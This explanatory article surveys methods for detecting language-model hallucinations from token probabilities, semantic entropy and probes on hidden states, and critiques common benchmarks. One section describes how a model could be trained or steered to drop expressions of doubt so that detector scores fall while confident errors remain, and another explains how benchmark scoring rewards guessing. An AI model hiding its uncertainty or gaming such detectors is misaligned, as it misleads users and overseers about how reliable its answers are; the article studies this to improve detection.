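# Using a language model's internal signals of uncertainty to reduce factual errors

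## False statements, uncertainty and the signals inside a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent but false statement a hallucination. Well-known examples include invented court cases and references. When the model is working from a source document, researchers also use the term for statements that the document does not support.

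As a language model writes, it computes many numbers that users don't see. Since the early 2020s, researchers have found that these numbers often differ between right and wrong answers. A program that needs little computing power could therefore use them to estimate which statements are likely to be false. A developer could then use the estimate to withhold an answer, correct it, or train the model not to give it. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of error.

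### Missing facts, wrong associations and contradicted documents

A model given the opening "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" may continue with "Portland", although it has no stored information about any Brenda Johnston. It may continue the same opening about Barack Obama with "Chicago". The model has plenty of stored information about Obama, but Obama and Chicago appear together so often in the training text that the association outweighs the correct answer, Honolulu.

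Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used these two names as examples in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* and separated the two cases by experiment. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a wrong answer as a wrong association if its predictions changed more than the average for correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 involved a strong association and 7,381 did not.

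A single wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact, though. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model answered correctly and consistently under a direct prompt but wrongly under another prompt with the same meaning. The model gave some of those wrong answers with high certainty.

A model can also contradict a document it was given, which is a different kind of failure. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and the model's summary gives 60. The correct figure was in the input, and anyone can check the summary against the contract alone. In this setting, a summary that adds a true detail from outside the contract also counts as a hallucination, because the contract doesn't support it.

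The word "confabulation" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary and changes with the random seed. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it for errors that survive every rewording they tried. Readers need to know which meaning is intended to interpret a claim about detecting confabulations.

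### Tokens, hidden states and a probe

A model processes text as tokens, which are word pieces, often three or four characters long. In the phrase "born in 2002", the year may take up two tokens, "20" and "02". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in large models, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list and mixes in information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

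If the birth year is an invention, the hidden state at "02" may carry some trace of that. A probe is a small classifier that looks for the trace. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a linear one:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.4, multiplying pair by pair and adding gives 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6. Adding b gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the probe's estimate is a 77% chance that the token belongs to a hallucination. A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains information about hallucinations, but not that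 the model uses it.

### Where to look for uncertainty

Hidden states are one of three main sources of uncertainty signals, and the three differ a good deal in price.

| Source | What the detector reads | Extra cost per answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured the tokens it wrote | Almost none | The model's output probabilities |
| Sampled answers | Differences in meaning between several answers to one question | Roughly 5 to 10 times the cost of one answer, plus the comparison | Only the text, in the simplest version |
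| Hidden states | The numbers behind a single answer | Almost none | The model's internals, and examples to train on |

Token probabilities are the simplest signal of uncertainty. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice, researchers add logarithms instead, and often divide by the number of tokens so that long answers do not look doubtful just because they are long. However, these probabilities mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model can put most of its probability on answers that mean Paris, but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Some commercial models do not expose their probabilities. A second, open model can score the text instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the score then measures the second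 model's uncertainty.

Sampling gets round the phrasing problem by comparing meanings. Ask a model for the capital of France several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and it will give Paris every time. Where it has no stored answer, the replies tend to scatter. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a number, semantic entropy. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers go into one group if each logically implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement they leave to another language model. In the simplest version, which needs no probabilities from the model, the formula is

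SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the number of answers in group k divided by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose a model is asked when a little-known footballer was born, and five sampled answers are "2002", "In 2002", "The player was born in 2002", "1999" and "2001". The first three mean the same thing, so the answers form three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or about 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning, and it would reach its maximum of ln 5, about 1.61, if they all had different meanings. Mistakenly counting each wording as a separate meaning would also give 1.61 here. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.59 in this example.

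If all five samples wrongly say that Obama was born in Chicago, the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for five correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method catches arbitrary errors but cannot catch consistent ones. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) uses the term "output consistency" for how concentrated a model's answers are on one option, right or wrong. Consistency and accuracy tend to go together in a model that is good at the task, so they are easy to confuse.

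Researchers became interested in hidden states because sampling takes a lot of computation. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, drew ten answers per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that reduces the computation needed. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states behind one answer, without further sampling once the probe is in use. Yax and colleagues instead asked ten open models how sure they were, and found that before any special training, stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

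### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each statement a score and flags those above a threshold that someone has to choose. If 100 of 1,000 statements are hallucinations, the base rate is 10%. At one threshold, the detector might flag 80 of the hallucinations and 90 of the 900 correct statements. Its recall, the share of hallucinations it flags, would be 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of correct statements it wrongly flags, would be 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged statements that are hallucinations, would be 80 out of 170, or 47%. With a base rate of 2% and the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 14%, because there would be far more correct statements for each hallucination.

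Papers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

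However, halving the scores would ruin their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Models can lose calibration in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. It therefore isn't safe to take a chat model's token probabilities at face value as its chances of being right.

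The ranking of the three sources by AUROC differs between studies. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of models and question sets and got 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. In 2025, Obeso and colleagues found the opposite order on long answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, where a linear probe scored 0.87 and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.71. Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. Farquhar's classifier learned from 400 questions per dataset, while Obeso's probe learned from long answers in which another model had used web search to label individual names, dates and citations. Obeso's test also used long answers, whereas semantic entropy was designed for short ones. Neither result establishes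 which signal is better in general.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-stage explanation of why a model might not answer "I don't know" even if it has internal signals of uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation of the errors that arise in pretraining. Models rarely make mistakes in spelling and grammar because these follow patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model must either have seen it in the training text or guess. They proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid, provided false statements far outnumber valid ones. Applied to birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of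 birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Post-training could then teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that might be right scores better than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which favours models that guess when they are unsure.

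OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy than the newer model. But if each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

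Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for mistakes in the instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake loses three points.

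Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested part of the argument in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the scoring subtracted one point for each mistake, abstaining raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52. Any detector that withholds answers can lower accuracy in the same way, and so make a model look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. The experiment did not show that a model trained under the new scoring would hallucinate less.

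Benchmarks are unlikely to be the only pressure towards confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one and pass that preference on to models through their ratings. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that no incentive can teach a model to recognise its own ignorance because nothing inside it corresponds to ignorance. That general claim is hard to reconcile with a probe that reaches an AUROC of 0.87. It is more plausible for wrong associations, where Cheang and colleagues found hidden states that look much like those behind correct answers.

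### Suppressing the falsehood or suppressing the doubt

The aim is to use the uncertainty signal to find false statements and remove them, either by correcting them or by having the model abstain. "Suppressing uncertainty" can mean this, but it can also mean removing only the signs of uncertainty, which makes matters worse. Suppose the footballer was born in 1999, and the model answers "Possibly 2002, but I'm not sure". Changing this answer to "2002" keeps the error and removes the reader's cue to check it. An engineer could also suppress the internal signal by altering the hidden states while the model runs (steering) until the probe's score drops, and still get "2002".

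Current detectors make this mix-up easy. Kim and colleagues took questions that models got wrong, varied the wording and settings, and sorted the questions by whether the model ever admitted uncertainty. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave an average score of 0.61 to questions where it did, 0.54 to confident errors that no rewording fixed, and 0.43 to errors that some rewording fixed. Scores varied widely between detectors, so these gaps are rough. Even so, a developer trying to lower the average score could make much of the reduction by training the model not to admit doubt, without reducing its confident errors.

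Kim and colleagues got better results from the opposite approach, adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know". Among wrongly answered questions, the share with persistent, confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some admission of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The detectors missed half of the confident errors that remained. An average detector score would combine these results, so a claim to have reduced hallucinations needs separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, before and after the change.

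## Labelling answers and training a detector on hidden states

A probe learns from examples, so someone has to decide which statements in the training text are false. This usually takes the most work, since fitting a linear probe to stored hidden states can take less than a minute. Early researchers reduced this work by using sentences already known to be true or false, or by replacing truth with a label that could be obtained from the model itself.

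### Early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained one of the first probes for false statements, called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). SAPLMA gives a language model a short statement, then passes the hidden state at the last token to a small neural network that predicts whether the statement is true. The network has three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has about 1.1 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not do well just by learning the vocabulary of one topic.

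Kossen and colleagues trained a detector without labelling answers as correct or incorrect. For each question, they had a model write one answer and stored the model's hidden states, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the threshold that kept the values within each group closest together, and trained a linear probe to predict the group from the stored hidden state. Anyone can make these labels for any list of questions without knowing the answers.

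The probes predicted the entropy group with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. As a check, Kossen's team gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on prompts with passages. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical question set with many yes-or-no questions. These leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could score well just by recognising the type of question.

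These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions, and better when they did not. They did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Like semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model makes consistently, because those errors are labelled "low entropy" in the training data.

### Labelling the details in a long answer

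A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a page of text mixes true and false details. Obeso and colleagues labelled each entity (a name, date, place, quantity or citation) in such text separately. Earlier fact-checking systems split text into claims and rewrote each claim as a separate sentence, which loses the link to the tokens the model wrote. An entity keeps its exact place in the text, so each of its tokens can be given the entity's label.

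Obeso's team needed prompts that would produce many errors. The existing LongFact collection has 2,280 prompts asking for facts, but the answers were often vague, so the team built LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. A language model listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and wrote 20 questions on each. The team added 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for research overviews with references, and 500 questions about landmark American court cases. They avoided less famous cases because models often refused to discuss them, and refusals contain little to label. Each prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible. The answers probably contain more names and dates than ordinary chatbot answers do, and perhaps more errors, so the base rate of errors in this data may not match the rate in a product.

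Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and marked them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers told it to judge each entity in context, so a real senator's name counts as an error if the sentence credits that senator with someone else's bill. It sometimes marked text that was not in the answer, so they discarded every entity that did not match the answer word for word. They counted both "not supported" and "impossible to verify" as hallucinations, so a true but obscure detail that the search did not find became a training example of a hallucination.

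A person who checked 50 random entities without seeing the labels agreed with 84% of them, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. In a larger test, a language model rephrased 100 Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates. The labelling method caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and missed the other 175 because it never picked them out as entities to check. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it checked in unaltered text.

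False positives can make up a large share of the entities labelled as hallucinations. Suppose the audit's rates apply to a set of answers containing 1,000 entities, 200 of them false. The labelling would catch 161 of the false entities and wrongly flag 126 of the true ones, so 44% of the "hallucinations" in the training data would be true. A detector that distinguished true from false perfectly would score an AUROC of only 0.78 against these labels, or 0.92 if half the entities were false. A probe that scored higher than this would have to be predicting some of the labelling model's mistakes too, perhaps by responding to how obscure a detail is.

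The team also had the larger Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers, which changed the AUROC of existing probes by only about 0.01. This shows that the labels depend little on which of the two models produces them. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because two models from one developer, using the same kind of search, are likely to share many mistakes.

Planted errors are easy to label exactly, but a detector trained on them may not work well on a model's own mistakes. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024) tested probes on tasks where a model works from a source document, and those trained on edited-in errors did poorly on errors that models had made unprompted. Labels for a model's own mistakes are noisier, but they train the detector on the kind of error it will be used to find.

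### Training on "born in 2002"

For each token i, the probe turns the hidden state hᵢ into a probability pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b). Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the labels. The standard loss is cross-entropy (CE), which is −ln pᵢ for a token labelled as part of a hallucination and −ln(1 − pᵢ) for any other token.

This causes trouble when the label covers more text than the error does. Suppose that a footballer was born in 2001 and the model writes "born in 2002". The label may cover the whole phrase, but only the last token, "02", is wrong. A sensible probe might give the four tokens these probabilities:

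| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| born | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 02 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The total is about 7.3, and nearly all of it penalises the probe for failing to flag words that are not wrong. If the loss looks only at the highest probability in the phrase, it is 0.11. Obeso and colleagues combine both versions:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

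The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all labelled entities s. The labels y are 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. A false entity adds little to the second sum if at least one of its tokens scores high, while a true entity adds little only if all its tokens score low.

The number ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the probe's highest-scoring token in each phrase is largely arbitrary, so it helps to learn from all tokens. Later, the second sum lets the probe concentrate on the most informative tokens. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 for the rest, because ordinary text would otherwise outweigh the entities. The lower weight also limits the harm from errors that the labelling missed, whose tokens are labelled "correct".

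### Choosing a layer and a token

Obeso's team read the hidden state 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Two other studies got their best results earlier in the model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that the best layers in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were the 14th, 16th and 18th, roughly the middle. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models and got the best results about 68% of the way through the two smaller models and 89% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one. On document-based tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues reached 95% of peak performance as early as layer 4.

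The length of the answer may explain some of this. The semantic entropy probes improved towards the last layers for very short answers, but more often peaked in the middle layers for full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly serve to choose the next word, which in a sentence may have little to do with whether the answer is certain.

A poor choice of layer does not hurt detection much. In Lee's comparison, the last layer gave an average AUROC of 0.918, the middle layer 0.941 and the best layer 0.952. Averaging the predictions of five probes, on the layers that did best in cross-validation on the training data, gave 0.954 and took about 35 extra seconds. This method also avoids choosing a layer by its test score. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averaged probes from every layer. The average beat a single layer chosen on the training data, and learning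 a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.0072. An equal average is therefore a reasonable default for anyone who does not want to search for a layer.

Which token to probe depends on when the warning is needed. A probe on the last token of the question can estimate the risk of error before the model writes anything, which saves computation if the model then abstains. Kossen et al. found this only slightly less accurate than probing the end of a finished answer. However, a single score for the question cannot show which detail of a long answer is false. Identifying that detail requires probing each token as the model writes it.

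Obeso's team score an entity by its highest token probability. In the example above, the maximum is 0.90 and the average is 0.33, so averaging in the harmless words would hide the error. But each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. This matters little for entities, whose median length is five tokens, but it could matter more for mathematics problems, where the team took the maximum over the whole solution.

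### Adding adapter weights

A linear probe only reads hidden states. Obeso and colleagues also tried changing them with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights added to the layers below the probe. They trained the adapters and the probe together so that true and false details become easier to separate.

The adapters also change what the model writes. To limit this, the team added a penalty to the loss:

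L_total = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_penalty

One version of the penalty is the ordinary pretraining loss, which rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which directly measures how far the adapters have moved the model's next-token probabilities. If the modified model gives token v the probability P(v) and the original gives it Q(v), the divergence is

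D = Σᵥ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v))

It is 0 if nothing has changed. If the original model gave two tokens 50% each and the modified model gives them 60% and 40%, it is about 0.02. The penalty averages this over all the tokens in a text.

The team measured the side effects on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 compared the modified model's answers with the original's, and a multiple-choice test called MMLU measured general knowledge:

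| Detector | AUROC on LongFact | KL divergence | Win rate against the original | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The KL penalty keeps nearly all of the gain in detection and leaves the model about as good as it was. The team recommends it, but their main results use the weak next-token penalty, which made this model's answers noticeably worse. A reader who uses the KL penalty should therefore expect AUROC slightly below the published adapter scores, by about 0.004 on this model. Another option is to leave the original model unchanged and run a second copy with adapters over its text, which takes extra computation.

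With a weak penalty and a probe on the last layer, some models improved by becoming more cautious. For example, when asked about a referee, Llama 3.3 70B still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. The team presents these few hand-picked examples as anecdotes.

### Results on long and short answers

For the main results, the team trained on about 25,000 answers, most of them long, from five models. The short answers were to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Recall is measured at a threshold where the detector wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities. Perplexity here measures how unlikely the chosen token was, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

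| Detector | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: recall | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 30% | 0.812 | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.712 | 30% | 0.842 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 39% | 0.810 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 65% | 0.948 | 86% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 72% | 0.983 | 95% |

On long answers, the linear probe catches about two thirds of the hallucinated entities at this threshold, more than twice as many as perplexity or entropy. It also takes far less computation than semantic entropy, which here meant cutting the answer off before each entity, sampling ten continuations and comparing their meanings. This setup is hard for semantic entropy because a sentence can often continue with several different true details. Much smaller training sets also worked. With 2,000 labelled answers from each of three other models, linear probes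 scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on LongFact, and probes with adapters scored between 0.87 and 0.89. Training only on short answers lowered probes' scores on long ones by about 0.10.

The scores cover only the entities that the labelling model picked out, so they don't measure how often a probe flags the ordinary words in between. A user watching warnings appear on screen would notice those flags.

The TriviaQA scores probably overstate how well all the methods work. The team asked the model each question five times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong, which removes the borderline cases. Mrykhin and Malykh did not filter their TriviaQA questions this way, and their linear probe scored only 0.755 on Qwen3 32B. The models, labels and training data also differ, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

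Token probabilities do even worse when used to judge whole claims. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) split Llama 3 8B's answers to 200 LongFact prompts into claims, and neither output probability nor entropy predicted which claims were correct better than guessing. On the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso's team got 0.76 from perplexity and 0.74 from entropy by measuring them only at the entities. Across a whole claim, uncertainty about the phrasing probably obscures uncertainty about the fact.

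A developer without access to hidden states can ask the model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination. This method had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. Training the model to answer this question helped only slightly.

### Do more complex detectors earn their cost?

Lee and colleagues tested how much a very simple detector could achieve. They took three datasets of ready-made correct and false answers, gave them to a model, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. If μ₀ is the average hidden state for correct answers and μ₁ the average for false ones, the mean shift is

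δ = μ₁ − μ₀

A new answer with hidden state h gets the score δ · h, which measures how far h lies in the direction of the false answers. This method only requires fitting the two averages. Across three models and three datasets, the score had an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, reached 0.952 with a strong penalty on large weights.

Most of that gap comes from the way the numbers in a hidden state vary together. If two of them nearly always rise and fall together, giving both full weight counts the same evidence twice. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this with the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of numbers varies together. With about 4,000 numbers per hidden state, Σ is hard to estimate from a few thousand examples. A stabilised estimate raised the score to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap,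 so a linear probe can capture most of what the mean shift misses.

Lee's team also removed the direction δ from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. Removing δ makes the two averages coincide, and logistic regression can't separate two groups with the same average, whatever the data. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that the signal depends on the mean shift. Their comparison with a non-linear network is more informative, because such a network could use patterns that a linear probe misses, but using one changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. None of 12 more elaborate designs beat logistic regression either, and SAPLMA's network scored 0.919.

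These results all concern ready-made answers supplied by someone else. In a small test on Qwen2.5 7B, the mean shift learned from such answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model generated itself. A simple probe may still be enough for generated text, but it would have to learn a different direction, and the experiments with ready-made answers don't show whether more complex detectors would do better on generated text.

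One study suggests that in small models too, a more complex detector gains little over a simple one that reads the same hidden states. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, compared a network that reads each token separately with several that also use neighbouring tokens. The most complex was built on BERT, an older language model. On the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, it raised precision for the first token of a hallucination from 32% to 54%, but recall fell from 39% to 23%. The two networks did about equally well on the remaining tokens. The simpler network probably lost little by reading one token at a time, because the language model has already mixed information from earlier tokens into each hidden state.

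Detectors that change the hidden states have done better. Adapters added about 0.04 to the AUROC on LongFact. Mrykhin and Malykh use a lighter method, prompt embeddings, which are a few extra vectors placed in the input as if they were tokens. Training adjusts these vectors and a linear probe while the model's own weights stay fixed. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the vectors and probe together have 24,577 numbers to train. The vectors influence every hidden state after them, so they can make information in those states easier to extract with the probe.

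The method beat a linear probe in eight of nine tests, which covered trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions with three sizes of Qwen3. The largest gain was on trivia with the 32-billion-parameter model, from 0.755 to 0.868. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both methods were close to guessing. The method also beat the probe in eight of nine cases when it used the hidden state from before the answer began and the probe used the finished answer. But both did poorly on a type of question missing from the training data.

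Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted their linear probe with a standard software library's default penalty on large weights. In Lee's experiments, a penalty 1,000 times stronger raised the score of a linear probe on the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. A difference of 0.02 could account for most of the smallest gains on Qwen3 but not for the largest. The comparison is worth repeating with the penalty tuned for both methods.

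Prompt embeddings also take much longer to train than a linear probe. A linear probe needs one pass over the training text to collect hidden states, and fitting it is then quick. Prompt embeddings need repeated passes through the whole model, because each adjustment changes the hidden states. Training them took about 85 minutes on one GPU for trivia with the 8-billion-parameter model, and about 27 hours for mathematics with the 32-billion-parameter model.

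Simple probes have also worked on much larger models. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whole claims in long answers and tested them on open models with up to 405 billion parameters. The probes were competitive with methods that sample many answers and used a small fraction of the computation. Lee's team found that detection on ready-made answers improved with model size. AUROC was about 0.86 to 0.91 in models below 2 billion parameters and nearly 0.98 at 70 billion.

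## Checking whether a benchmark score measures detection

A probe can score well on ready-made answers, like those in Lee and colleagues' tests, either by detecting falsehood or by picking up an easier difference between the true and false examples, such as length or wording. Knowing who wrote the false statements and who labelled them helps distinguish these two explanations.

### What four common benchmarks contain

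For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They tried a first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then added 380 more without this filtering. Each question comes with true and false reference answers. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer for each of 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7% of the questions.

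Lin's team designed TruthfulQA to test the answers models generate, and they count "I don't know" as truthful. Researchers testing a detector can instead feed a model the reference answers and see whether the detector separates the true ones from the false. A high score shows that the detector can distinguish common myths from facts in sentences that people wrote. It is weak evidence that the detector can catch invented names and dates, because these are not myths that a model could have learned from its training text.

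For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant passage, and asked it to write a plausible but wrong answer. ChatGPT did this in two ways and then picked the more convincing result. For a question about a politician's party, the right answer was "Conservative" and the false one "Labour Party". The team collected 30,000 false answers this way, divided equally between question answering, dialogue and summarization. Separately, people labelled 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies and found hallucinations in 19.5%. Detector studies often use the larger set, where a high score shows that a detector can tell ChatGPT's deliberate inventions from reference answers.

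*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains errors that models made without being asked to. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and a model writes its response from them. Six models received 2,965 prompts of three kinds: answering questions from web passages, summarizing news, and describing a restaurant or bar from structured data (data-to-text). In one typical error, the response gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, while the passage gives weeks 24 to 30.

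Two people independently marked the unsupported phrases in each of RAGTruth's 17,790 responses. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on the exact phrases. They also marked true details that the documents did not mention, so a high score on RAGTruth shows that a detector finds unsupported statements, not necessarily false ones.

*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench, which takes about 10,000 of its 15,000 answers from HaluEval and 900 from RAGTruth, two older datasets. The other 4,000 answer questions about financial reports, medical research, COVID-19 and general reading passages. For half of these, GPT-4o changed the right answer as little as possible so that it contradicted the document. Experts checked 200 examples and agreed with 94% of the labels. A high score on HaluBench therefore mainly shows that a detector can find errors that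 were written deliberately.

### Clues in the wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests 22 detection methods on these four benchmarks and two others, one medical and one legal. It runs every method on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other models. It argues that in four of the six datasets, all except RAGTruth and HaluBench, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the false one. A detector could then do well by comparing two pieces of text.

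To demonstrate this, they built a baseline called TxtEmb, which never uses the language model. It turns an answer into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measures how closely this list t matches that of the reference answer:

s = cos(t(answer), t(reference))

The cosine is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. TxtEmb had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on the medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

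The 0.98 is less damning than it looks, because TxtEmb's input includes the reference answer. In HaluEval the correct example is normally identical to the reference answer, so comparing the two almost always identifies it. A detector in a product has no reference answer. The result shows that the task is trivial when the prompt contains both answers, but not that the wording of a single answer reveals that it is false. HaluEval's original test showed the model only one answer at a time, so this leak depends on how later researchers write their prompts.

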